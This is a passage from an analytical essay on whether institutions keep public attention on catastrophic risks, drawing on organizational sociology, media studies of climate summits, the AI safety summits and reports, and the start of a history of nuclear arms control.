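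Leicht made a similar argument. He called the AI safety institutes the main positive lesson of the period, because they had built up expertise and met much less resistance than regulation did. He thought advocates might have done better to spend the first window funding these institutes and giving them a firm legal basis. He predicted that recommendations from an established government body would then carry weight in the next window, but he offers no earlier case in which this happened.

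It also assumes that the body still has its experts when the incident happens. If the risk of closure is highest about five years after a body starts work, some bodies will close before they are needed, and others will formally exist but have lost most of their specialists. Opponents also prepare between windows. Leicht expected the coalition that fought SB 1047 to return faster and more effectively, since its members now know one another and have already tried out their arguments. An institute may therefore help legislators produce a good bill within weeks of an incident without making the bill more likely to pass.

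## The case that institutions keep an issue by making it smaller

Critics of institutions think that when an organization outlasts the scare that created it, it usually ends up working on a much smaller problem. A government or foundation first faces a broad demand to deal with a danger, and the people assigned to it turn that demand into work that fits a budget and a weekly schedule. Turning an urgent concern into regular procedure is called routinization, and some of it is necessary, since somebody has to inspect reactors in years when nothing goes wrong. The critics object to narrowing, which happens when an organization studies fewer parts of a risk or is allowed to speak about fewer of them.

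An agency's work can narrow while it keeps its name, staff and budget, so neither Kaufman nor Lewis would have recorded anything wrong with it. The theorists behind this view studied a socialist party, a dam-building agency, business regulation and the civil rights movement, so their arguments apply to nuclear weapons or pandemics only by analogy.

### Officials who put the organization first

The German-born sociologist Robert Michels asked in 1911 why the German Social Democratic Party, which was committed to democracy and revolution, was cautious in practice and run by a few people. In *Oligarchy*, an excerpt from his book on political parties, he argued that thousands of members cannot settle daily business by discussion, so they delegate it. As the work gets more complicated, salaried professionals replace the volunteers. From 1906 the party trained such professionals at a school in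 Berlin. Of 141 students Michels counted, 52 already worked for the labor movement, 49 got jobs in it as soon as they finished, and 40 had to go back to manual labor.

Officials who live on a party's wages have a strong reason to keep the party going. According to Drochon's *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy*, Michels thought these officials would put the party's survival ahead of anything its members wanted, until the party became "an end-in-itself". Later writers called this goal displacement. Michels used the idea to explain why Europe's socialist parties did not oppose the First World War, even though their doctrine required them to. The parties depended on the national state for their existence and would not risk a fight with it.

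This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and Michels believed that most officials meant well. The head of a small safety agency may put off a report on one subject for a year because it would anger the minister who sets the budget. After ten years of such delays, the agency no longer has anyone who knows the subject.

Max Weber, Michels's mentor, sent him objections in December 1910. One was that leaders can be more radical than their followers. Later critics added that most Social Democrats wanted better living conditions more than a revolution, in which case the officials were doing what members asked. A critic who accuses a risk agency's staff of abandoning the worst dangers likewise has to show that somebody once expected them to work on those dangers.

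### Bringing opponents inside

Philip Selznick described co-optation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. In a passage quoted by Betz (1964) in *Philip Selznick*, he defined it as absorbing new elements into an organization's leadership or policymaking to avert threats to its stability or existence.

The authority had powerful enemies, including private electricity companies. It let the region's agricultural colleges run its farm program. These colleges were close to the Farm Bureau, a lobby dominated by better-off farmers. In return, the authority gained local allies who defended its power program. But the farm program then did little for poor tenants, and the authority came to oppose other New Deal agencies that tried to help them. It also retreated from its plan to keep a wide strip of land around its reservoirs in public hands.

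Selznick distinguished this kind of bargain, in which outsiders gain real power, from one in which they gain only committee seats and a share of the blame. Michels had already described something like the second kind. When German party and union leaders could not suppress the Young Socialists, they set up a central committee to guide them, with four members each from the party, the unions and the Young Socialists. The party and union members could therefore outvote the Young Socialists two to one.

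*Power Plays*, Richard Colignon's later history of the authority, puts more weight on conflict within the New Deal and on "ruthless domination". On that reading, some of what Selznick called co-optation may have been defeat. An agency that loses a fight, unlike one that makes a bargain, may get nothing for what it gives up.

### Reassuring the public

In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), the political scientist Murray Edelman examined why people stop complaining. He wrote about "quiescence", which anyone can observe, rather than "apathy", because nobody can observe a state of mind. People may be quiet because they do not care, because they think protest is useless, or because they are satisfied, and Edelman concentrated on satisfaction. Some groups want resources, such as money or the freedom to act, while others want a sign that someone has suppressed a threat.

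Edelman developed the idea in his 1964 book *The Symbolic Uses of Politics*, which the economist Arnold Kling quotes at length in Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010). Edelman argued that small, well-organized groups follow the details of regulation and get the resources, while the large, unorganized public gets a statute. He claimed that the provisions that least affect who gets what receive the most publicity, and that people who never receive the promised benefits seldom protest. For example, the Federal Communications Commission stressed broadcasters' duty to the public most when it was approving greater concentration of ownership.

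The argument implies that founding an agency to deal with a risk may end public alarm about it, whatever powers the agency has. Edelman's theory adds the belief that someone is taking care of the problem to Downs's reasons why people lose interest.

American pollution polls from the 1970s only partly fit this argument. People stopped bringing the subject up after the EPA opened, but Downs would have expected that even without an agency. Their worry about air pollution also grew, even though most thought the country was making progress.

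In a blog post, Kling described the planned American consumer finance agency as symbolic reassurance. A reader commented to ask why, in that case, banks were fighting over who would run it. Industry opposition is a useful check on whether a body is only symbolic, because companies rarely spend money opposing one that cannot affect them.

### Funding the moderates

Foundations can narrow a cause simply by choosing which groups to fund. In the 1970s the sociologists McCarthy and Zald argued that paid staff and outside money accounted for much of the activism of the previous decade. Jenkins and Eckert tested this in 1986 by combining newspaper data on civil rights protests with data on grants to civil rights organizations. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of University of Wisconsin lecture slides, they found that the protests came before the outside money, contrary to McCarthy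 and Zald's account. Funders favored moderate organizations, increasingly so after the mid-1960s, and gave less after 1973, when disruption had declined.

Jenkins and Eckert concluded that the money had "channeled" organizations in a more moderate direction, but did not find that funders had simply bought the movement off. Some grants went to groups known to be militant, apparently to support them, and the money did not seem to distract activists from the Black Power agenda. Protest may also have declined because Congress had passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964 and the Voting Rights Act in 1965.

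A funder can also shift a movement without changing any group in it, by supporting groups it already agrees with, which then grow while the others do not. HistPhil's *Movement Capture and the Long Arc of the Black Freedom Struggle* (2020) cites the historian Karen Ferguson, who found that the Ford Foundation and the Congress of Racial Equality shared moderate liberal ideas and that their relationship was not a straightforward case of co-optation.

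Megan Ming Francis's *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) documents a change in one organization's agenda. Francis studied the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation. She coded the NAACP's board minutes from 1911 to 1940 to compare how often the board discussed racial violence, labor, education and voting. Racial violence was the most discussed of these topics every year until 1931, after which discussion of education rose sharply.

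At first the fund refused to shape its grantees' plans, and in 1922 and 1923 it paid for publicity against lynching. In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader and the fund's only Black director, advised it to make lynching its first priority and ranked school funding last of five. In May 1929 the directors stopped accepting applications and began designing projects themselves. In 1930 they gave the NAACP the largest grant it had ever received, for a legal campaign against segregated education. The fund held three of the five seats on the committee overseeing the money. Francis calls this process movement capture, and expects it to happen most often when an organization is young or short of money and has few other funders.

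Her evidence is unusually direct, but it does not settle how much the NAACP was pushed. Johnson also sat on the three-man committee of the fund that proposed the large grant, so he was on both sides of the negotiation. The NAACP also kept working against lynching, and lobbied for another federal anti-lynching bill in the 1930s.

Sometimes funders put the restriction in writing. According to the organizers' magazine The Forge, the farmworkers' leader Cesar Chavez accepted foundation terms that ruled out pressure on the "economic sphere", meaning the growers. His funded work moved towards educational services for farmworker families.

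### Keeping an issue dull

Baumgartner and Jones, whose account of bursts of policy change supports the defenders of institutions, also explain how specialists keep other people out. In what they call a policy monopoly, a small set of officials and interest groups controls both the decisions on an issue and the accepted way of describing it. *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) describes how members protect this control. They may argue first that the problem is largely solved and the solution only needs carrying out, then that the remaining work is too dull to interest outsiders or too technical for them to understand. Members who lose an argument keep quiet about it, because they would have less influence if more people joined in.

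A monopoly keeps public attention low while it lasts, but outsiders can break the monopoly by taking the issue to a court, another committee or the press, and by describing it in a new way. Baumgartner and Jones found that this had happened in American policy on tobacco, pesticides and nuclear power, among other issues.

Standing bodies that preserve expertise about a danger may also help the public forget it. Their staff answer reporters in careful technical language, and because these bodies exist, a minister can say that someone is in charge. Some of the people best able to raise an alarm now work for them. A country's growing capacity to deal with a danger could therefore be part of the reason its citizens lose interest in it.

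The claim that institutions make an issue smaller would be as hard to prove as the claim that agencies keep attention up. Governments usually create agencies when attention peaks, and interest would have fallen afterwards anyway.

Staff may also have reason to keep people worried. Edelman (1973), in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*, examined how government actions shape people's sense of threat as well as reassurance. If legislators fund work on whatever frightens them, officials who want their agency to survive will emphasize the danger. Michels's argument implies that officials will protect the organization, but whether they do this by staying quiet or by raising alarm depends on who funds it.

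### Signs of narrowing

Each of these mechanisms should leave traces that an outsider can look for, although every trace also has a more innocent explanation.

| Mechanism | Observable sign | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Survival replaces the original goal | Staff drop from their reports the topics that anger whoever funds them | Another body has taken over the topic, or new evidence makes it less important |
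| Co-optation | The mandate changes after outside interests gain seats, or critics take jobs and stop criticizing | The critics changed their minds, or their contracts forbid public comment |
| Reassurance | Officials cite the agency as proof that the danger is under control, and attention falls although the agency has few powers | The public got bored, or the danger really did shrink |
| Channeling by funders | Groups protest less after receiving grants, or rewrite their aims to match the funder's | The movement won, or its members were exhausted |
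| Policy monopoly | Specialists call the issue solved or technical, and officials consult the same few groups every time | Few other people understand the subject |

Timing helps to separate these explanations. A topic that disappears from an agency's reports after a minister complains about it, while the evidence of danger stays the same, is much more suspicious than one that disappears after a reassuring study. Internal records are better evidence than timing, because they can show what staff wanted to do before they knew what would be funded. Public silence is the hardest sign to interpret, because a critic who joins an agency may be arguing harder than ever in meetings. The comparison therefore has to include what the agency does as well as what the critic publishes.

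### When narrowing is worth the price

Defenders can accept that all this happens and still think it worthwhile. Michels himself called organization "the weapon of the weak in their struggle with the strong", because a worker alone could not resist an employer. If a broad organization would have collapsed, the fair comparison is between a narrow organization and no organization. By 1925 the NAACP was badly short of money and had no large donor in view for its work against lynching other than the Garland Fund. The education campaign that the fund paid for led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court decision against segregated schools.

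Governments may also have to break a risk into smaller questions before they can act on it. Cairney points out that ministers have no time for most issues, so specialists have to handle them out of public view. A question such as how to ventilate hospitals may get an answer only because it is small and boring enough for a few experts to settle.

Research on social movements supports both sides. Piven and Cloward argued in 1977 that organizations tame poor people's movements and reduce the disruption that wins concessions. According to the University of Wisconsin slides, the long debate that followed ended with agreement that organizations do tame movements but sometimes help groups win. NCRP's *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2023) credits four nonprofit organizations with most of the leadership of the civil rights movement, including the one that staffed Martin Luther King's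 constant travel. Suzanne Staggenborg's study of American abortion-rights groups found that professional staff and formal rules made groups more stable in bad times but also moved them towards conventional tactics.

An organization has to judge how much it can give up before the bargain stops being worthwhile. Fifty years after his book on the Tennessee Valley, Selznick (2000), in *On Sustaining Research Agendas*, warned against letting co-optation compromise too many of an organization's goals, which implies that some compromise is tolerable. When the organization works on a risk, it matters most which part of the work it gives up. An agency that stops studying minor accidents loses much less than one that stops studying accidents that could kill millions, unless somebody else studies the deadlier ones.

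Groups that refuse to narrow an issue may help the ones that do. In 1984 Herbert Haines found that funding for moderate Black organizations rose between 1950 and 1970. He concluded that militants had increased it, because their disruption made funders more willing to support moderates. If the same is true of other causes, a cautious official body benefits when its loudest critics stay active.

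## Whether scheduled reports and summits bring attention back: climate and AI

Supporters of standing bodies claim that a scheduled report can put a danger back in the news in a year when nothing has gone wrong. Climate change is the best test of this, because governments have held a conference on it almost every year since 1995, and researchers have counted newspaper articles before, during and after those conferences. AI has a much shorter record, with four summits, two full scientific reports and a UN panel that the General Assembly set up in 2025.

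### How the climate calendar works

Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. Their delegates meet in plenary session to decide which reports to produce and agree on outlines. Governments and scientific organizations nominate experts, and the IPCC's elected officers choose the authors, who work unpaid. The authors write several drafts and collect comments from outside experts and governments. Delegates then meet the authors and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which tends to leave out anything that one government rejects. The IPCC announces the publication date well ahead and gives registered journalists an embargoed copy, so editors can plan their coverage and environment ministers know when they will need to respond.

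The IPCC's main climate reports come out in clusters, years apart. Each cycle produces three main volumes and a synthesis, all published close together at the end. The sixth cycle's reports appeared between August 2021 and March 2023, after a gap of nearly seven years broken only by a few special reports. The dates also depend on politics. At successive sessions from January 2024 to October 2025, governments could not agree on when the seventh cycle's main reports should be ready. Some wanted them by 2028, in time for the next global review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time.

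The climate conferences are more firmly established, because the UN climate treaty of 1992 requires its members to meet every year unless they decide otherwise. These meetings, called Conferences of the Parties or COPs, have taken place every year since 1995 except 2020, when the pandemic forced a postponement. A permanent secretariat in Bonn organizes them, and the UN's regional groups take turns hosting. Negotiators usually meet for two weeks, and ministers join them for the second. Under the Paris Agreement, adopted at the 2015 conference, each country must also submit a new climate plan every five years, nine to twelve months before the conference that will consider it. This gives national ministries a deadline too, but a weak one, since most governments missed the one in February 2025 and faced no penalty.

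### What newspapers do when a conference meets

Schmidt, Ivanova and Schäfer (2013), in *Media Attention for Climate Change around the World*, made the widest comparison. They found 152,125 articles mentioning climate change in 37 leading newspapers from 27 countries between 1996 and 2010. To compare newspapers of different sizes, they divided each month's count by the total number of articles in the same newspaper. On average, 0.62 percent of articles mentioned climate change.

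Coverage rose in many countries at once during the conferences. The 2009 conference in Copenhagen coincided with one of the highest peaks in the whole period, and coverage also peaked after IPCC assessments. But the size of the rise depended heavily on where the meeting was. During the 2007 conference in Bali, Indonesian newspapers gave climate change 3.2 times as much attention as in the six months before and after, compared with an average of 1.4 times in the other countries.

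A second study by the same team, *What drives media attention for climate change?* (Schäfer, Ivanova and Schmidt, 2013), compared possible causes of coverage in two newspapers each from Australia, Germany and India over the same fifteen years. It used time series regression, which estimates how much coverage in a given month changes with events, after accounting for its usual pattern. Conferences raised coverage in all three countries, but extreme weather did so only in Germany. The European Journalism Observatory's *Climate Change Coverage*, summarizing both studies, concluded that politics drove coverage more than the weather or the output of climate scientists did.

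Later work supports the finding on conferences, but also shows that their effect passes quickly. In *Climate change in news media across the globe*, Hase, Mahl and colleagues (2021) analyzed 71,674 articles published in ten countries between 2006 and 2018. They found that attention was often associated with political and scientific events, and partly with societal ones. Over those thirteen years, attention was considerable but no longer increasing, although a conference was held every year.

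Wozniak, Wessler and colleagues (2021), in *The Event-Centered Nature of Global Public Spheres*, looked for effects that outlasted the event by counting weekly climate articles in two newspapers each from Germany, India, South Africa and the United States, from July 2012 to the end of 2019. In conference weeks, the German newspapers together published about 13 more climate articles than usual, the Indian ones about 14 more, the American ones about 11 more and the South African ones 2 more. Dividing the study's totals by its 391 weeks gives an average of about 9 climate articles a week in the German newspapers and about 2 in the South African ones, so a conference more than doubled coverage in both countries. In India and the United States it added about 60 percent.

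Coverage soon returned to its earlier pattern in all four countries, except possibly after the Paris conference of December 2015. After Paris, the Indian newspapers published about 11 more climate articles a week than before, and the American ones between 2 and 3 more. German and South African coverage showed no lasting change. The conference may not be the reason for the increases, because the comparison is only between the years before it and the years after. India's newspapers could have become more interested in climate change over those years anyway.

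### Conferences, reports, protests and weather

The most detailed estimates come from Lochner, Stechemesser and Wenz (2024), in *Climate summits and protests have a strong impact*. They collected about nine million articles published in nine German newspapers between 1990 and 2021, and identified more than 90,000 about climate change. In an average week, these made up 1.56 percent of the articles. Their model compares each newspaper with itself over time and allows for years that were unusual for all the newspapers, such as those of the pandemic. It also separates the effects of different kinds of event that happen close together.

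The table gives the total rise over all the weeks in which a rise was detected. For example, a total of 2.6 percentage points could mean a rise of 0.8 points in one week and smaller rises in four others. The last column gives the ratio of the rise in climate coverage to the rise in coverage of the event. A figure above 1 means the event prompted articles on climate change that did not mention the event, and a figure below 1 means many articles about the event never mentioned climate change.

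| Event in Germany, or worldwide for conferences and IPCC reports | Weeks with a clear rise | Total rise in climate coverage (percentage points) | Rise in climate coverage relative to coverage of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN climate conference | 5 | 2.6 | 1.03 |
| IPCC report | 2 | 1.1 | 1.31 |
| Extreme rainfall | 2 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Climate protest | 4 | 0.49 | 3.34 |
| Heat wave | 1 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

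The climate conference raises coverage more than any other single event. Coverage starts to rise a week before it opens and stays higher until three weeks afterwards, and in the opening week it is about 51 percent above the long-run average. An IPCC report has less than half the total effect, over two weeks, but the articles it prompts cover a wider range of topics, while conference coverage is mostly about the conference itself.

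These effects are still small compared with a whole year's coverage. At 1.56 percent a week, climate coverage adds up to about 81 percentage points over 52 weeks, so the 2.6 points from a conference are roughly 3 percent of the annual total, and an IPCC report adds a little over 1 percent. The table also shows the effect of a single event, and bad weather can occur several times in a year. If the effects simply add up, three episodes of extreme rainfall would bring as much climate coverage as one conference.

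Some of that weather coverage may exist only because of earlier scientific work. Lochner and colleagues found that German newspapers reported on heat waves throughout the three decades, but that heat waves increased coverage of climate change only from 2012 onwards. In the 1990s, heavy rainfall may even have slightly reduced it. They link the change to the growth of attribution science, which estimates how much more likely climate change has made a particular heatwave or flood. Reporters need such research before they can say what a heatwave has to do with carbon dioxide. The timing fits, although newspapers were also becoming more interested in climate change in general. Their finding is the best evidence so far for the argument that experts help determine what people think a disaster is about.

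### World coverage up to COP31

News coverage of climate change has fallen despite the annual conference. The Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) at the University of Colorado Boulder tracks 131 newspapers, radio stations and television outlets in 59 countries, its director Max Boykoff told CU Boulder Today (2026). According to MeCCO's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025), coverage in 2025 was 14 percent lower than in 2024 and 38 percent below its 2021 peak, making it the tenth highest in the 22 years on record.

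Newspaper coverage of climate change rose by nearly the same proportion in the month of the climate conference in 2024 and 2025. In November 2024, when governments met in Baku, coverage was 24 percent higher than in October, according to MeCCO's *Get ahead of the game* (2024). In November 2025, when they met in the Brazilian city of Belém, it was 23 percent higher than in October, according to MeCCO's *Moral failure and deadly negligence* (2025). But coverage in November 2025 was still 24 percent below that of November 2024, and lower than in October 2024, before the Baku conference began.

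The effect of hosting appeared again. Coverage rose by 48 percent in Latin America, 25 percent in the European Union and 9 percent in North America, but fell by 42 percent in the Middle East. In Asia, it rose by 18 percent in November and then fell by 37 percent in December, according to MeCCO's *The climate crisis intensifies* (2025). That left Asian coverage about a quarter below its October level, though climate coverage may be slow at the end of the year anyway.

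The only example of a year without a climate conference is 2020. Newspaper coverage of climate change was 81 percent higher in November 2021, during the postponed Glasgow conference, than in November 2020, according to MeCCO's *The real mask-to-mask climate negotiations* (2021). But the pandemic and an American presidential election filled the news in November 2020, and climate coverage was already as high in October 2021 as in November, so the conference can explain only part of the difference.

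Attention continued to fall in 2026. MeCCO's *Uncharted territory* (2026) put the year's coverage almost 28 percent below that of 2025, although the gap had narrowed to 9 percent in July. COP31, held in Antalya, Türkiye, in November, ended without an overall political decision, although de Barros (2026), in *O balanço da COP31*, notes that some of the separate negotiations made progress. Saudi Arabia and Russia wanted to undo what earlier conferences had agreed on fossil fuels, and the European Union, Panama and small island states resisted. Kommersant's *Провал COP31 стал одной из низших точек в глобальной борьбе*, a Russian digest of the foreign press, called COP31 the longest climate conference in history. According to one of the articles it translated, talks had last ended without an agreement in Copenhagen in 2009.

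Conflict on that scale did not attract more coverage in France. Torrente (2026), in *COP31*, compared French radio and television during the last four conferences for QuotaClimat, a group that campaigns for more environmental coverage. She found that environmental coverage had fallen by 38 percent since the 2023 conference, to the lowest level of the four. QuotaClimat has an interest in showing that coverage is poor, and one country's broadcasters may not be typical, but MeCCO's figures also show a decline.

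Schmidt and colleagues saw signs that attention to climate change declined after the 2009 Copenhagen conference. They suggested that journalists and others were frustrated with slow progress and that the financial crisis had distracted politicians. A fixed meeting brings reporters back each year, but it also gives them a regular occasion to report that nothing was achieved. Climate change also competes with other problems for attention. Another article in Kommersant's digest, explaining why COP31 had struggled to gain momentum, listed fears about artificial intelligence among the problems that now occupied leaders and ordinary people, alongside wars and economic instability.

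### From coverage to public concern

More coverage of a risk does not necessarily make the public more worried about it. Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) tested this for the United States in *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*. They combined 74 surveys into a quarterly measure of concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010, then compared five possible influences on it: extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, statements and votes by political leaders ("elite cues"), and campaigning by groups on either side. They also accounted for the economy.

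Elite cues and economic conditions had the largest effects on public concern. Media coverage also mattered, but it depended largely on what politicians did and how the economy performed. Extreme weather had no effect on concern in the country as a whole, and spreading scientific information had very little.

This counts against the idea that an assessment report revives concern by informing people. It counts less clearly against conferences, which are partly occasions for elite cues such as speeches by presidents and ministers. The study cannot settle whether conferences revive concern. It covers one country and only 36 quarters, and a rise lasting a few weeks could easily disappear in a three-month average. It also ended before German newspapers began to connect heatwaves with climate change, and American newspapers may have changed in a similar way.

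### The American withdrawal

If politicians matter this much, the absence of American officials could weaken climate reports and summits more than the loss of American money. On January 7, 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organizations and agreements, including the IPCC and the 1992 climate treaty. Withdrawal from the treaty takes effect a year after the UN receives formal notice, so the United States was still legally a party when COP31 met. Its departure from the Paris Agreement, which Trump had ordered a year earlier, took effect later in January 2026. The IPCC has no treaty to leave, and the order told officials to stop taking part in it and to stop funding it, as far as the law allowed.

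Governments held COP31 on schedule, and American scientists can still write for the IPCC. In 2025, after the US administration stopped sending delegates to IPCC sessions, a group of universities working with the American Geophysical Union began nominating authors in the government's place.

Withdrawing from an agreement can itself draw coverage. Wozniak and colleagues found that Trump's 2017 announcement of the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement produced more coverage in American newspapers than in those of the other three countries. But a withdrawal can be announced only once, and a country that stays away from the annual summits gives reporters little to write about. In 2025 the US government sent no delegation to the summit in Belém, and North America had the smallest increase of any region where coverage rose. Distance from Brazil does not explain this, since coverage rose more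 in Oceania. The figures do not show how much of the gap was due to the American absence.

### AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

No treaty requires governments to meet about AI. Each summit so far has happened because a government offered to host it, and the host has chosen the title, the guests and most of the agenda. The British government invited 28 countries and the European Union to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The participants, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models.

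South Korea and Britain hosted the next meeting, the AI Seoul Summit, in May 2024. They dropped the word "safety" from the title but kept the subject on the agenda and added innovation and inclusion. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure severe risks from their models and at what point those risks would be intolerable. This was arguably the most specific safety promise from any of the summits.

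France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. Its declaration, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, dealt with access to the technology, jobs and energy use, and mentioned safety as one of several desirable qualities. About sixty countries signed, including China, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain had started the series with a summit on AI safety, and its government complained that the declaration gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

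India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Security and trust was one of seven themes, along with economic growth, science, skills and access to computing power. Nearly ninety countries and international organizations endorsed the declaration, this time including the United States and Britain. AI companies made new voluntary commitments to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These are useful, but very different from the thresholds for intolerable risk that companies had promised in Seoul to set. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

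More governments have taken part in the summits as the declarations have focused less on catastrophe, but the change in focus did not necessarily cause the rise in participation. India and France had their own reasons to care about investment and access, and a declaration on those subjects may be easier to sign. Still, an organizer who wants many governments to take part has little incentive to return to the Bletchley agenda. The gaps between summits have also lengthened, from under seven months between the first two to a year between the third and fourth.

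### The AI equivalents of the IPCC

The scientific side of the process has kept closer to its original subject. At Bletchley, governments asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a report on the state of AI safety science. He published an interim version just before the Seoul summit and the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts and an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The second edition, published in February 2026, covered the capabilities of general-purpose AI, the risks from misuse, malfunction and wider social effects, and ways to reduce those risks. Bengio confirmed that the United States, which had backed the first edition, did not back the second.

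In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The 2025 resolution scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027, each alongside an existing UN event. The panel, which does not cover military AI, must produce a summary report for each dialogue.

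| | IPCC | *International AI Safety Report* | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who created it | Two UN agencies, in 1988 | Governments at Bletchley, in 2023 | The UN General Assembly, in 2025 |
| Funding | Voluntary contributions from governments; authors unpaid | The British government runs the secretariat | Support from the UN Secretariat, within existing resources |
| Interval | Five to eight years, with special reports in between | About a year so far | One year |
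| Who has the last word on the text | Governments approve the summary line by line | The chair and the writers, after comments from governments' nominees | The members of the panel |
| Meeting that receives it | Annual conference required by treaty | The next AI summit, if a country offers to host it | Annual Global Dialogue |

A short interval suits AI better than the IPCC's long cycle would. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* was going out of date within a year, so Bengio's team published two updates, in October and November 2025. But the report is less secure than the IPCC. It relies on the British government alone for its secretariat, and no treaty or statute requires a third edition. The series could end without a vote if a minister spent the money on something else. Writers who do not need governments to approve their text can be franker, but governments can more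 easily ignore findings they never approved.

The UN panel has a broader base, because ending it would require the General Assembly to change or drop its mandate. But UN officials use the phrase "within existing resources" when no new money is available, and the organization has been cutting staff. Ministers do not have to submit anything like a national climate plan at the dialogue, so a government can send a junior diplomat to make a statement and do nothing more.

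### Whether any of this has raised attention to AI risk

Nobody appears to have measured how much an AI summit or report raised news coverage, or for how long, using methods like those Lochner and colleagues used on the German newspapers. The climate results suggest a modest rise for a few weeks, larger in the host country. They also suggest that the added coverage could be about the event itself and the host's preferred subjects. Journalists in New Delhi had investment deals to report, and in Paris a large part of the story was Vice President Vance's refusal to discuss safety. Counting all articles that mention AI would make both summits look successful even if little of the coverage was about risk.

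Interest in AI risk seems to have weakened in 2024 and 2025, although governments held two summits in those years and Bengio's team published its first full report. Sceptics can cite this against summits and reports, but it would be unfair to expect a summit to prevent a decline, since thirty years of climate conferences have not prevented declines in public concern about climate change.

A proper test would use a fixed set of newspapers in perhaps ten countries, including the summit hosts Britain, South Korea, France, India and Switzerland. Researchers would calculate the weekly share of articles about harm from AI, separately from articles about AI in general, from at least a year before the release of ChatGPT. They would also need the dates of summits, reports, major model releases and accidents, so that they did not attribute coverage of a new chatbot to a summit. If the share about harm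 rises during a summit, the meeting is bringing the risk back to public notice. If coverage of AI rises but the share about harm falls, the meeting is drawing attention to something else.

The effect of reports needs to be analysed separately from that of summits. All three versions of Bengio's main report came out within about two weeks of a summit, so a rise in coverage at those times could come from either. The October and November 2025 updates are more useful because no summit was close to them, and the UN panel's reports will provide further dates. Results from so few events will be uncertain whatever the method. The AI series has four summits, while Lochner and colleagues had data on about 26 climate conferences.

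Answering the question fully would require both newspapers and a monthly poll. The poll should ask the same people, or at least comparable samples, the same question about AI risk each time, along with an open question about the country's most important problems. Both questions are needed because American pollution polls in the 1970s gave opposite impressions depending on which kind pollsters asked. Monthly polling could also catch a rise that a quarterly measure, like the one Brulle and colleagues used, could miss. A polling organization that started now would have a baseline before the Geneva summit, due in 2027.

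## Whether experts can carry an issue without the public: nuclear arms control

Governments hold climate conferences partly to get the public's attention, but the American specialists who worked on nuclear arms control after 1963 mostly talked to officials, one another and a few Soviet scientists. Hardly anyone else was interested at the time, so those years are a good test of whether a network of experts can keep work on a danger going without the public.

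### How Americans stopped worrying about the bomb

In the 1950s American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests scattered radioactive fallout around the world. By 1959 strontium-90 was turning up in wheat and milk, and in October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the two countries close to war. The historian Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) traces how fast public fear of nuclear war then faded. In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16 percent did, and the subject soon dropped off the list of problems people named. When a 1969 Gallup poll asked for the two or three most important problems facing the nation, 63 percent named Vietnam and 2 percent named the danger of nuclear war.

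The protest groups shrank too. The Student Peace Union disbanded after only 25 delegates came to its convention in the spring of 1964. SANE, the best-known group campaigning against nuclear tests, turned to the Vietnam War, and in 1969 it dropped "Nuclear" from its full name.

Boyer's polling figures came from different sources, and he did not say whether the pollsters had used the same wording each time. Some people who answered "Vietnam" in 1969 may also have feared that the war would turn nuclear. But magazines also published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons after 1963, so the drop in attention was probably real. As with pollution in the 1970s, people's opinions changed less than their attention. The beliefs about nuclear war that Americans reported in surveys stayed remarkably similar throughout the four decades after Hiroshima.

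The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate approved in September 1963, was a success for the protesters and the turning point in Boyer's account. It banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The treaty stopped most of the fallout, but the United States conducted more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. Boyer argued that this treaty and the ones that followed gave an "appearance of progress" while the United States and the Soviet Union kept building weapons rapidly. He accepted that some of the relief was reasonable, because war seemed less likely once relations with Moscow improved.

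Boyer also blamed the invisibility of underground tests, the publicity for cheap nuclear electricity, and the Vietnam War, which took up most of the activists' time. The experts also contributed. By the 1960s nuclear strategy belonged to a small group of civilians at research institutes, who wrote in jargon and relied on secret data. Their theory of deterrence held that neither side would attack if the other could always strike back, which made a growing arsenal sound safe. Boyer found that even Students for a Democratic Society, the main radical campus group, assumed in 1963 that the managers in Washington were rational enough to avoid a nuclear war.

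This is close to the reassurance that Edelman described, though here it came from experts' theories as well as from government action.

### The people who went on working

Scientists from both sides of the Cold War had been meeting at the Pugwash conferences since 1957. The RAND Corporation, a California research institute funded mainly by the Air Force, employed many of the leading strategists. Another group formed around Harvard and MIT, and held a seminar on arms control and a summer study in 1960. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which came out of this work, described arms control as cooperation between enemies to make war less likely, less destructive and less expensive to prepare for. It did not require either side to disarm, and some disarmament campaigners continued to resent Schelling and Halperin for that.

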